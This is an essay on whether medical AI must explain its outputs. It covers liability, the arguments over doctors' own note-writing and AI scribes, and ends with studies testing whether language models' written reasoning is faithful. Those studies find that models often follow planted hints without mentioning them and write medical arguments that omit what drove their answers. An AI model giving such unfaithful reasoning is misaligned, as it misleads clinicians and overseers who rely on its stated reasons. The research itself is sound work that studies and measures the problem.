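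In the first of their two cases, a program analyses biological signals to predict whether patients will need to return to hospital within 48 hours of discharge. It gives two patients the same prediction. Patient A lives in the city centre, has private insurance and could easily come back if the prediction was wrong. Patient B lives in a rural area, is underinsured and tends not to seek care when needed. A wrong prediction would put B in more danger, so a court might find that the doctor should have considered these circumstances. An explanation of how the program weighed the biological signals would not have helped the doctor do so.

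The doctor does need to know that the program uses only biological signals. If it also used the patient's address, she might count the distance from the hospital twice. She should also ask what outcome the program learned to predict. Someone who stays at home while seriously ill never appears in the data as a readmission, so a program trained on readmissions could learn to rate people like B as ready to leave. As in the pneumonia case, its measured accuracy would not reveal the problem.

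In the second case, a doctor enters a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT to explore the differential diagnosis. McCradden and Stedman thought the doctor would bear any liability, because when they wrote, OpenAI warned people not to use ChatGPT for medical advice and regulators had not approved it as a medical device. They compare ChatGPT to a search engine, which doctors have used for decades. A doctor can reasonably search for information, but it would be unreasonable to adopt a random result as the diagnosis. ChatGPT's suggestion could also fix the doctor's attention on a single diagnosis. She should consider what a doctor in her position would do without ChatGPT, what other evidence supports the decision, and how much harm each option could cause.

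This advice works well for a differential diagnosis because the doctor can check each suggestion by other means. If ChatGPT prompted the woman's doctor to consider a clot, the Wells score and the D-dimer would justify the next step, and ChatGPT's reasons would not matter. The advice is harder to apply to a validated system that detects something no doctor could find unaided. London would let the doctor rely on such a system, even though a colleague without it would have decided differently.

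McCradden and Stedman also tell doctors to document their reasons thoroughly, especially where a patient could come to harm. So they would keep the diagnostic rationale in the note but not require one from the software. Berz's framework for negligence is stricter, because a doctor can have a duty to follow an output only if she can understand it in clinical terms.

### Whether language models should show their reasons

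Language models complicate this division of labour because they produce written reasons that resemble a doctor's. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, including McCradden, accept in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) that generating intermediate steps can make a model more accurate and its outputs easier to evaluate, but they object to presenting those steps to users as an explanation. The steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and users often see only a smaller model's summary of them or a label such as "analysing".

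They expect text that appears to weigh evidence and revise assumptions to make the model look like something that thinks and could therefore take over a judgment. In their view, whether users defer to the model also depends on whether they believe it knows more than they do. A doctor who believes this may let the output replace her own weighing of the evidence. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

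They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons meant for users, and having AI training courses warn against it. They are open to changing their minds if someone shows that the written reasoning is faithful and useful and helps people reject wrong answers.

Two of their objections would remain even if the reasoning were faithful. One is that readers may not reject a wrong answer even when they see a faithful account of how the model reached it. Only experiments with users can settle whether they do. The other is that medical judgment draws on many sources, so a model's output can't be its sole basis. But a specialist's opinion can't be its sole basis either, and a family doctor may still want to know the specialist's reasons.

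Hiding a model's reasons would also make it harder for a doctor to notice that the model had overlooked a fact, such as the patient's use of the contraceptive pill. Written reasons can reveal such an error even if they had no effect on the model's answer, because the doctor is checking a claim about the patient, not about the model. Software that hides its reasons could fail the FDA's independent-review criterion and so remain a regulated device. That result fits London's preference for testing over review by the individual doctor.

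A general-purpose language model is harder to test. London would restrict a system to validated tasks, but a doctor can ask a chatbot almost anything. Lack and colleagues warn against the "fallacy of composition", inferring from good results on one task that a system is competent at others. Even a program that is good at finding pneumonia on chest scans may do badly with rarer diseases or unusual patients, and a chatbot has far more untested uses.

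### How the ethical literature divides

Freyer and colleagues searched three databases for English-language, peer-reviewed papers published from 2016 to 2024. They kept 44 that gave ethical reasons for a position on whether medical AI must be explainable. Of these, 27 held that explainability is not a general requirement and 17 held that it is. Three of the 17 also called for models that people can understand directly, such as decision trees, arguing that post hoc explanations of opaque models can't be trusted.

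The count is a poor guide to the strength of the arguments. The papers are not independent, and McCradden alone co-authored four of the 27. Many of the papers that reject an explainability requirement still recommend that developers disclose a system's risks, benefits and intended uses. Freyer and colleagues point out that the count may overstate the disagreement between the two sides, since authors use "explainability" and "transparency" in different ways.

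In some of the papers, the requirement depends on context. The review counts 14 such papers in its summary but 13 in its results, and sorts them into three overlapping groups.

| What the requirement depends on | Papers | Typical argument |
|---|---|---|
| The risk or reach of the decision | 7 | Decisions with more serious consequences need more justification |
| Current practice and the available alternatives | 6 | A region with few specialists may accept a less explainable system |
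| The values and abilities of patients or clinicians | 5 | People differ in how much explanation they want and can use |

Ten of the 27 papers on the "not required" side reject a general rule requiring explanations but accept that some uses of AI may need them.

The criteria can conflict. A program that decides whether the woman gets a scan would need a fuller explanation than one that reminds her of an appointment, because a missed clot could kill her. But if she lived far from any radiologist, the lack of alternatives might justify using an opaque program to read her scan.

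### Replies to the double-standard argument

Some critics accept London's standard for drugs but deny that AI is enough like a drug. One version of this reply, presented by Blackman and Veerapen, is that the results of drug trials usually carry over to other hospitals, while a program's accuracy can fall sharply even at another hospital in the same city. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was about 90 percent accurate on well-lit, centred images. In practice, many images were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system often failed to read them.

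A doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient, even if she doesn't know how the drug works. She might decide against it for a patient unlike those in the trials.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can make the same comparison for a program if its developers disclose whose data they used. They regard poor performance in new settings as a fault in the program or its training data, which open development practices can reveal without an explanation for each output. This is convincing, but it means an accuracy figure alone is not enough. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it could make a model unreliable in new settings or lead doctors who use it to make worse decisions.

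Cinà and colleagues argue that regulators can require testing and decide separately when to ask for explanations, so they don't have to choose between the two. They also argue that explanations can make testing more efficient. Trials are slow and expensive, and many fail, so a developer who can see that a model relies on something medically implausible can discard it before any patient takes part. Caruana's pneumonia model illustrates this benefit.

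They also dispute the comparison with drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the user has to understand how such a device can fail. They add that interpretable models are not always less accurate, citing one for predicting strokes that matches the most accurate machine-learning methods and is as easy to interpret as the scoring systems doctors already use. Where such a model exists, London's trade-off between accuracy and explanation does not apply. These replies address his argument directly because they concern patients' outcomes, but they show more clearly why developers need explanations than why a doctor needs one for every patient.

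Cinà and colleagues defend explanations for individual patients by distinguishing between types of data. A blood glucose level is meaningful by itself, unlike a single pixel. If a tool reports that a prediction depended mainly on a patient's glucose and weight, the doctor can consider whether that is sensible. But she still would not know how the tool combined them, as the two programs with identical SHAP values showed.

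Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations even when they only approximate how a system works. Scientists learn from models they know are literally false, and people rely on experts whose explanations may not match how they reached their judgments. An approximate explanation may still help a doctor predict how a system will respond to a change in the patient's data, or decide when to follow the system's advice. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone.

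This defence works better against Ghassemi and colleagues than against London. A trial can test whether explanations improve decisions by comparing the same program with and without them, and London would have no reason to object to whichever version did better.

Hatherley and colleagues also identify a serious drawback of unfaithful reasons. They imagine a manager who rejects a proposal because it threatens her own role but blames the budget. A lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but finding more money would not change her decision. Similarly, an explanation might attribute the woman's low risk to her normal oxygen level. If that level fell the next day, her doctor would expect the program's risk estimate to rise, but it might not change if the program had never relied on her oxygen level.

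Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, challenges London's claim that doctors are opaque too. Even if a doctor can't report her reasons, other people may find them in the norms she absorbed in training and at work. For example, an investigator might discover that an emergency department keeps mistaking clots for muscle strains because senior doctors teach trainees to treat chest wall tenderness as decisive. Adams thinks AI decisions lack a reliable link to such social norms.

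Tracing clinicians' habits to their sources explains patterns better than single decisions, and patients and courts usually ask about single decisions. The contrast with AI is also less clear for language models. They learn from medical writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so an investigator could trace some of their habits too.

### Replies that change the question

Adams mainly argues that "explicability" belongs beside the four principles medical ethicists commonly use, which are to do good, avoid harm, respect patients' autonomy and act justly. Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed adding explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it. Critics replied that any duty to explain already follows from the other four. Adams accepts that explicability serves those principles but thinks it should be included as an enabling principle, because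 it sets the conditions for applying them to AI. A hospital that doesn't understand a system may be unable to tell whether the system is harming patients or treating them unfairly, or whom to hold responsible.

London could reply that trials reveal harm and that audits can compare error rates between groups of patients. But auditors find only the differences they think to look for, and an error rate doesn't determine who should be held responsible for the errors. Adams is therefore asking for accountability as well as accuracy.

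Theunissen and Browning focus on the organisation behind a clinical AI system rather than on its individual outputs. Patients consent to surgery largely because they trust the training, certification and oversight of surgeons, and a consent form would do little without it. Theunissen and Browning think that accuracy scores and heat maps depend on trust in the same way. They propose "institutional explanations", in which the people responsible for a system tell doctors what it is for, how they designed and tested it, whose values shaped it, and when they will audit it again.

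They apply this idea to the pneumonia model. A list of influential features would have placed asthma near the top and left the doctors as puzzled as before. The doctors needed to know that the predictions assumed each patient would receive the usual care. Engineers and doctors would have had to work together to discover this and pass it on.

Theunissen and Browning's concern with later audits comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had independently tested it. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible early on, when doctors had little else to go by. Eight months later the virus, the patients and medical knowledge had all changed, so the original justification no longer held.

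Much of this resembles London's own programme of designated uses, varied test data and continued checks. Theunissen and Browning add a duty to explain the evidence to doctors in terms they can use and pass on to patients. They describe a friend of one of them who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Staff pressed her to accept another round because a program predicted that this would make her cancer less likely to return. They couldn't tell her how developers had trained the program or which cancers it handled best, and they gave little weight to how much she dreaded more treatment. An institutional explanation would have helped with her questions about training and performance, but would not have told her why the program made this prediction for her.

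*"Just" accuracy* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) argues that patients are owed reasons because clinical decisions affect their health and must not be arbitrary. It applies this argument to the allocation of scarce resources, where giving a resource to one patient means denying it to another. Many countries rank patients who need a liver transplant by their risk of dying soon, using a formula with three blood measurements. Britain's newer system uses 28 facts about the donor and the recipient, and its weights can still be inspected. Neural networks can predict more accurately how well a particular liver will do in a particular patient, but they can't show how much each fact contributed to the prediction.

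Developers can leave out a patient's home address or occupation, but a neural network may reconstruct much the same information from the remaining data. A patient could then lose her place on the list because of something that should have been irrelevant, and neither she nor her doctors would know. Rueda and colleagues accept that better predictions could still save more lives overall, but they argue that a fair procedure must also let people see and challenge the grounds for a decision, particularly when someone may die as a result.

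They don't reject opaque systems altogether. They are less worried about a program that only sets the order in which patients get intensive care beds, if everyone will eventually get one. They also cite research in which people tended to choose accuracy over interpretability when a system for allocating scarce treatments could not offer both. But public preference doesn't settle what a hospital owes the patient who misses out. If the woman with chest pain missed the last available scan because a program ranked her below someone else, the program's low error rate would be a good reason for the hospital to use it, but she still couldn't tell whether it had ranked her low for a medical reason or because of where she lives.

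## Whether clinicians' notes report how they reached the diagnosis

If a doctor had decided who got that last scan, the woman could have asked why, but the reasons the doctor gave might not have been the ones that led to the decision. London's double-standard argument gets much of its force from this possibility. If doctors' rationales are reconstructed afterwards, requiring AI to report its reasoning faithfully holds it to a higher standard than people.

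### How well people know their own reasons

The best-known evidence that people often can't say what caused their judgments comes from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it hadn't. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a judgment tend to name a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

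In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and readily explained a choice they had not made.

Medical training teaches doctors many plausible reasons for a diagnosis. A doctor who explains a diagnosis of muscle strain will mention moving furniture and tender ribs because textbooks connect them with strains, whether or not they influenced her. But unlike a shopper comparing stockings, a doctor who adds up a Wells score and waits for a D-dimer result takes deliberate steps that she can later recall. She can report those steps accurately even if she can't say why a clot seemed unlikely to begin with.

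Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts fairly well if they speak them aloud while working on a problem, and much less well if someone later asks them why they did something. Most notes are the less reliable kind of report. Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney (2021) report in *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* that most general practitioners write their notes at the end of the consultation, often after the patient has left.

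By the time a doctor writes the note, the diagnosis may have changed what they remember. Kostopoulou and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Arkes and Harkness in which people who had made a diagnosis were shown a list of symptoms. They wrongly "recognised" symptoms that fitted the diagnosis but that they had never seen. Among symptoms they had seen, they were more confident of having seen the ones that fitted. So a note can be wrong about the findings as well as the reasoning, even if the doctor writes it honestly.

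### How early the diagnosis arrives

Doctors start forming diagnostic impressions within seconds of meeting a patient, according to research that Kostopoulou and colleagues cite, and these impressions influence what they ask next. Takeuchi and colleagues write that diagnostic reasoning becomes automatic with experience, so doctors become less aware of it. An experienced doctor may therefore know less about how she reached a diagnosis than a student who worked through it slowly.

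For *Anatomy of diagnosis in a clinical encounter* (2022), Khazen, Sullivan and colleagues recorded 28 urgent care visits to seven doctors in the Boston area. In 24 visits, the doctor mentioned a possible diagnosis before finishing the physical examination. In 17, the researchers found no separate stage at which the doctor delivered a diagnosis.

One patient had a painful, swollen toe. While still taking the history, the doctor said it was most likely gout, not an infection. By the end of the visit the doctor was more certain, and pointed out that the same toe had swollen a couple of months earlier and that only the toe was red and tender. A SOAP note of this visit would list the history and examination before the diagnosis of gout, as if the doctor had formed no view until both were complete.

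The recordings don't show how many of these diagnoses the doctors made by recognition, because a doctor can voice an early guess and then test it thoroughly. In 10 of the visits, an uncertain suggestion became more certain later. Doctors can also have an idea well before they mention it. Still, the standard order of a note doesn't reliably match the order of the doctor's thoughts.

### Comparisons of notes with what happened

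Kostopoulou and colleagues tested whether GPs record mainly what fits their own diagnosis. Each of 34 British GPs saw 12 actors who had learned detailed scripts. The GPs used their usual record system for six of the actors, and for the other six they used a program that suggested possible diagnoses at the start and made symptoms easier to enter. Five other GPs judged which items in each script were relevant to each diagnosis the participants gave.

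| Average per consultation | Usual system | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Items recorded | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| Items relevant to the GP's own diagnosis | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Relevant items as a share of all items | 71% | 63% |

With the program, the GPs recorded about 1.2 more items that fitted their diagnosis and 2.4 more that did not. Kostopoulou and colleagues conclude that cognitive bias leads doctors to record selectively.

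The study doesn't show whether a GP whose note contained only signs of a muscle strain left out other findings or never asked about them, because it compared the notes with what the actors could have said, not with what they did say. If the GP never asked, the note is an accurate report of a narrow enquiry. Every GP also used the program in the later of two sessions, so practice may account for part of the difference.

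A Quebec study, *Assessment of family physicians' performance using patient charts* (2007), compared doctors' notes with what they recalled. Assessors for the province's licensing authority rated 25 randomly chosen family doctors on 25 to 40 charts each, both from the charts alone and with the help of an interview in which the doctor talked through cases using the chart as a prompt. The two ratings agreed 81 percent of the time on diagnostic accuracy, 74 percent on treatment plans and 69 percent on the choice of investigations. The study concludes that chart review alone misses important information about the quality of care. But the doctors were explaining themselves to the body that licensed them, so they had good reason to make their work sound better than the charts showed. Assessors who read the same charts also agreed with each other only moderately, which may explain some of the differences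 between the two ratings.

Recordings avoid the problem of recall. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared 49 recorded visits at clinics for American veterans with the notes that 11 clinicians wrote afterwards. An assessment and plan appeared in 45 of the notes, but only 31 accurately reflected what was said about problems the patient had raised, and only 21 did so for problems the clinician had raised. The Regenstrief Institute's *Study finds that issues patients raise during medical appointments often don’t appear* (2024) describes the study as one of the first to make this comparison.

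Patients' records sometimes omit even the diagnosis. In *Documentation of delirium in the VA electronic health record*, a mental health team diagnosed delirium in 25 patients at the bedside and reported each diagnosis to the researchers by email. The diagnosis was missing from nine of these patients' records.

Notes may also misrepresent how sure the doctor was. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* examined working diagnoses at a British hospital and found that about half named a single condition. Nearly three quarters of those recorded no uncertainty. Some of these cases were probably straightforward, and the records can't show which doctors had unrecorded doubts.

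These studies show that notes omit a great deal, but none of them tests whether the reasons in a note are the ones that produced the diagnosis. *How and when do expert emergency physicians generate and evaluate diagnostic hypotheses?* (2014) came closer by interviewing doctors with the help of video from a head-mounted camera, though this method still relies on memory. For a stronger test, similar to those run on language models, researchers could give doctors pairs of cases that differ in one finding, see whether the diagnosis changes, and compare the result with the reasons the doctors write down.

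### Billing, lawsuits and copied text

A doctor who knows why she made a diagnosis may still write something else, because other people will use the note. In the United States, the charge for a visit now depends mainly on how complex the doctor's decisions were. To bill at a higher level, she must show that the visit qualifies on at least two of three measures: the problems she dealt with, the information she reviewed and the risk involved in managing the problems. She can instead bill based on the time she spent.

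For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, many of whom said they wrote with billing in mind. One explained that notes should include the options a patient turned down, because discussing them also took time. A neurosurgeon made sure that notes recorded the weeks of physical therapy that insurers require before they approve an operation.

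These rules at least give doctors a financial reason to write down their thinking, rather than just to write more. The emergency physician Carl Berdahl, interviewed in *How Often Does Doctor's Note Match What Happens in Exam Room?*, says his team sent observers to check doctors' notes because longer notes could bring in more money and a few keystrokes could produce pages of text. But paying for complexity makes a written differential harder to interpret. In the longer note about the woman with chest pain, listing a possible clot supports a higher charge than listing a muscle strain alone, so a reader can't tell whether the doctor worried about a clot during the visit or added it afterwards.

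Fear of lawsuits has a similar effect. According to Ghaith, Moore and colleagues in *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice*, documentation plays a part in 10 to 20 percent of malpractice suits, and poor records make lawyers more willing to take a case. One specialist told Guo and colleagues that she had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" to protect herself in case she was wrong. The cautious phrase may well be more accurate, but doctors will write it whether they are certain or have real doubts, so a colleague can no longer tell from the phrase how sure they were.

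Some text in a note may not record anyone's thoughts about the patient. The law firm Marshall Dennehey warns in *Documentation Do's and Don'ts* that copying old findings or problem lists without checking them is among the most common and dangerous habits in record-keeping. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) describes template-built notes of 18 to 20 pages for fairly minor complaints. In a 2008 survey summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians* (2011), more than half of the doctors admitted to questionable practices, such as recording information they had not obtained themselves.

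### Rationales drafted by AI scribes

Other people have long written down doctors' reasons. On hospital ward rounds, a junior doctor often records what the group decided and why. *Exploring reasoning mechanisms in ward rounds* found that the content depended on who was writing, and one intern said the written version "ultimately becomes our sort of gospel". Doctors with human scribes have sometimes written the rationale themselves. In *Impact of a medical scribe on clinical efficiency and quality*, doctors wanted to write the assessment and plan and had the scribe spend less time on it.

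AI scribes can also draft the assessment and plan. The 30 clinicians in Guo and colleagues' study used Abridge, a commercial product, and could edit its drafts before signing them. Half worked in primary care and half in other specialties, and most had used Abridge in more than 50 visits. They described four main reasons for editing.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it (of 30) |
|---|---|
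| To correct errors of fact, transcription or speaker | 17 |
| To add detail and precision for the specialty | 25 |
| To meet billing and legal standards and match the evidence | 25 |
| To make the note more professional and quicker to read | 26 |

The counts don't show which reason matters most. The interviewers showed everyone examples of edits chosen to match patterns from their earlier research, so clinicians were likely to mention those patterns. People who had stopped using the product were probably also underrepresented.

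In the interviews, several clinicians complained that the drafts turned possibilities into facts. One would tell a patient "possibly this" and find it written up as definite. Another found that the draft treated a diagnosis as confirmed unless she said aloud that a test was meant to confirm it. Drafts also omitted symptoms the patient had denied, presented the doctor's diagnosis as the patient's own words, and turned passing remarks into separate diagnoses. Specialists often had to rewrite the differential because the draft read like a generalist's.

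These mistakes all happen because the software works from the conversation, and doctors don't say everything they think. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, clinicians reported that the system did not reliably capture the reasoning behind their questions. The woman's doctor asks about recent surgery because she is thinking about a clot, but a transcript contains only the question and the answer "no". The software might leave the clot out of the draft, or infer from the question that she considered one and add a reason for rejecting it.

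If she signs the second draft, the note will look like the longer note in the worked case, but it will be much weaker evidence of what she thought. A rationale she wrote herself, even one she reconstructed after the visit, shows that she could produce those reasons at the time, whereas her signature on a draft shows only that she accepted them, perhaps after a quick glance. Chen and colleagues warn that automation bias can lead doctors to miss errors in a draft, and that doctors may hand over the thinking along with the writing. They cite early evidence, from essay writing rather than clinics, that people who write with a language model remember less of the text and feel less ownership of it. Similarly, a few of the English clinicians found that the automated summaries did not remind them of the visit as their own notes did.

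The edits could restore some of the lost value. If the draft did not mention a clot and the doctor added her estimate of 15 percent, that sentence came from her. But a court would need both the draft and the edited note to see this, and some edits bring a note closer to what an insurer wants rather than to what the doctor thought.

The recording could be better evidence than any note, because it captures what the doctor said before she knew the outcome and before she tidied up her account. But Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, point out that a provider may destroy recordings to protect patients' privacy, which would leave doctors to find errors from memory. Doctors have also begun to adapt what they say to the software. Some of the Irvine doctors described their findings aloud during the examination or summed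 up the plan at the end of the visit. Some of the English clinicians thought reasoning aloud was good practice, while others found that it disrupted the conversation.

### The note as a commitment

The evidence so far supports London's view that doctors don't reliably report how they reach a diagnosis. One reply is that a note can be useful without reporting this. In the longer note, the doctor commits herself to several claims: the woman's pulse was 104, her legs were normal, the pill and the pulse justified an estimate of 15 percent, and a negative D-dimer lowered it to about 2 percent. Even if the doctor settled on a muscle strain as soon as she heard about the furniture, a colleague can examine the legs again, and an expert witness can challenge the estimate or repeat the arithmetic.

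The commitment also exposes the doctor to criticism if she applies her reasons inconsistently. If she tells one patient that a fast pulse raises the risk of a clot and ignores a fast pulse in the next, a colleague can ask her to explain the difference. The philosopher Uwe Peters argued in 2022 that people who give a reason for a decision tend to adjust their later thinking and behaviour to fit it. On this view, a reason the doctor came up with only after making one decision may guide her later ones. Adams argued that doctors absorb norms in training, and even rapid recognition can be rational if it follows those norms.

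The weakness of this reply is that readers check a doctor's reasons against findings she recorded herself. If she left out the swollen calf because it didn't fit a muscle strain, her reasons will match her recorded findings. The next clinician can examine the patient again, but a court two years later usually can't. The practical conclusion is that doctors should record all the symptoms they observe as well as the diagnosis, as Arkes and Harkness advised in 1980. Kostopoulou and colleagues' program made this easier, and the notes became less one-sided.

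Doctors can also write notes that commit them to very little. "Low suspicion" is hard to prove wrong, and a doctor who uses a template listing every dangerous cause of chest pain claims to have considered them all without explaining why she rejected any. A note is most useful when it contains specific findings and a judgment that could turn out to be wrong, whether or not it accurately records the doctor's thinking.

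### Whether an AI's rationale can bind anyone

A language model could write the longer note word for word, and its rationale would be as useful as the doctor's to a colleague checking the claims about the pulse and the pill. But the model can't lose its licence or be cross-examined, and giving a reason in one case doesn't oblige it to apply the same reason to the next patient. Peters thinks AI explanations lack the self-regulating effect that reasons have on people, and that they may mislead users who expect that effect.

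A doctor who signs the model's rationale takes on the commitment herself. This works for anything she can verify, such as the woman's use of the pill or the arithmetic after the D-dimer. But she can't commit the model to anything. Even after confirming that the woman's oxygen level is normal, she can't promise that the model would react if the level fell.

The developer is better placed to guarantee that the reasons its product displays predict how the output will change when the patient's findings change, and it could accept liability if they don't. At present, developers can use their licences to leave the final decision and the liability with the doctor, as the developer did in the Alabama heart-screening case.

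The case for faithful AI reasoning therefore doesn't depend on whether doctors' notes are faithful. People can hold a doctor to her stated reasons afterwards, which partly makes up for her limited insight into how she reached the diagnosis. They can rely on a program's stated reasons to predict what it will do for the next patient only if someone has tested whether its output depends on those reasons.

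## Whether an AI model's written reasoning reports how it reached the diagnosis

Researchers can give a language model the same patient's case many times, changing one fact each time, which they can't easily do with a doctor. Since 2023, such tests have repeatedly found that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that affected its answer and cite factors that didn't. The tests have weaknesses, so their headline figures need careful reading.

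### Four conditions for faithful reasoning

Suppose a model concludes that the woman with chest pain has a muscle strain, and cites her normal legs, tender ribs and negative D-dimer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Fazl Barez and colleagues, gives four conditions for faithfulness, which would apply to this reasoning as follows.

| Condition | What it requires | How the reasoning could fail |
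|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each stated step affects the answer | The model would give the same answer if her calf were swollen |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning | The model took "muscle strain" from a referral letter and wrote reasons to fit |
| Completeness | The text discloses every critical cause | The model also relied on her age but never mentions it |
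| Soundness | The reasoning meets the standards of the field | The model treats tender ribs as ruling out a clot |

Soundness doesn't quite belong with the other three conditions. If the model dismissed a clot because the ribs were tender, a text that gives this reason accurately reports bad reasoning, and a colleague would want to see it. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason badly and report it faithfully, yet they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

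They also examined how often researchers assume that a model's written reasoning is faithful. They collected 1,000 preprints from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought, and used GPT-4o to sort them by how heavily they relied on this assumption. In 217 of them, a method or safety argument would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect the model's computation. For example, a method might find a model's errors by reading its reasoning. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers (40 percent). The team made extra checks on the medical papers, but 35 is a small sample, and GPT-4o's sorting was rough. When the team classified 100 of the papers by hand, its ratings were within one level of GPT-4o's on a five-level scale for 80 of them.

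### How the two main tests work

In the removal test, a researcher takes a question that the model has already answered with written reasoning, removes one step of that reasoning, and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the step probably mattered. The researcher can delete the step from the model's text and let the model continue from what remains, or delete the underlying fact from the patient's description. In the woman's case, the researcher would delete either the model's sentence about the D-dimer or the D-dimer result itself.

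In the hint test, the researcher asks the model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as "a senior colleague thinks this is pneumonia". If the model switches to pneumonia, the hint is the likely cause, because nothing else in the question has changed. The researcher then checks whether the model's reasoning for the second answer mentions the colleague.

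Barez and colleagues describe two results from outside medicine. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose the option in that position when answering new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

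Neither test covers all the conditions. A model that mentions every hint may still pad its reasoning with irrelevant steps. Deleting part of the reasoning can leave text so unlike what the model would write that the model's response reveals little about how it normally works.

### Three commercial models on 100 exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on three models released in 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. The tests used 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

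In the removal test, each model gave up to five reasons and quoted the phrase in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out one phrase at a time and asked the question again. In the hint test, they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the question.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before any removal | 92% | 86% | 89% |
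| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Correct after a removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Chose the option in a wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Reasoning mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

About nine in ten removals therefore made no difference to the answer. The rest spoiled more answers than they corrected in all three models, although Afolabi and colleagues report the reverse and take it as a further sign that the stated reasons were not the real ones. In their figures for ChatGPT-5, removals corrected 31 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled only 5 percent of the right ones, but there were only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Each round of removals thus corrected about 2.5 answers and spoiled about 4.6, which is why accuracy fell. The phrases the models cited had some effect, though seldom enough to change an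 answer.

The hints had a much larger effect. When the hint was correct, all three models answered correctly at least 99 percent of the time, and none of them mentioned the hint. When the hint was wrong, only Claude 4.1 Opus ever mentioned it, and that model chose the wrong option about 80 percent of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. A doctor who saw the hint in the reasoning could at least discount the answer. The other two models would have given her a medical argument for the wrong diagnosis without mentioning the hint.

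The set-up probably made the models look worse than they would in practice. A line stating the correct answer is close to an instruction, and developers train these models to follow instructions. The researchers also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning and checked for mentions of the hint by searching for set phrases, so they could have missed a subtle one.

They also repeated a version of Turpin's test, in which the correct answer to all three example questions was B. When the correct answer to the next question was not B, the models still chose B only 1 or 2 percent of the time. At least on these questions, a weakness that badly affected models in 2023 had almost disappeared by 2025. Results for one generation of models may therefore not apply to the next.

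In the last part of the study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
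| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: gives clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: easy to understand | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The model that physicians rated least accurate gave the answers that laypeople found easiest to understand. Laypeople trusted ChatGPT-5 (3.98) and Claude 4.1 Opus (3.91) almost equally, although the physicians saw a clear difference in accuracy. The panels were small, the laypeople averaged about 25 years old, and agreement within each group was only moderate.

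These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because the raters saw only the text. The physicians gave all three models more than 4 out of 5 for logical consistency, but two of them had never mentioned the hints that changed their exam answers. Rubrics that grade the quality of reasoning don't measure faithfulness either.

### Hints in the full reasoning and in the final answer

Many newer models write out long reasoning before giving the user a shorter answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, checked both texts for planted hints. They were concerned that in real records, doctors may copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it reads as established history.

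The researchers added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical exam questions. In one version, the sentence gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option, and in the other it only asserted that the wrong option was correct. They tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1 from 2025 (R1-14B), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 2025 and GPT-5.4 from March 2026. They used a subset of 1,153 questions to check whether the models mentioned the misleading sentence.

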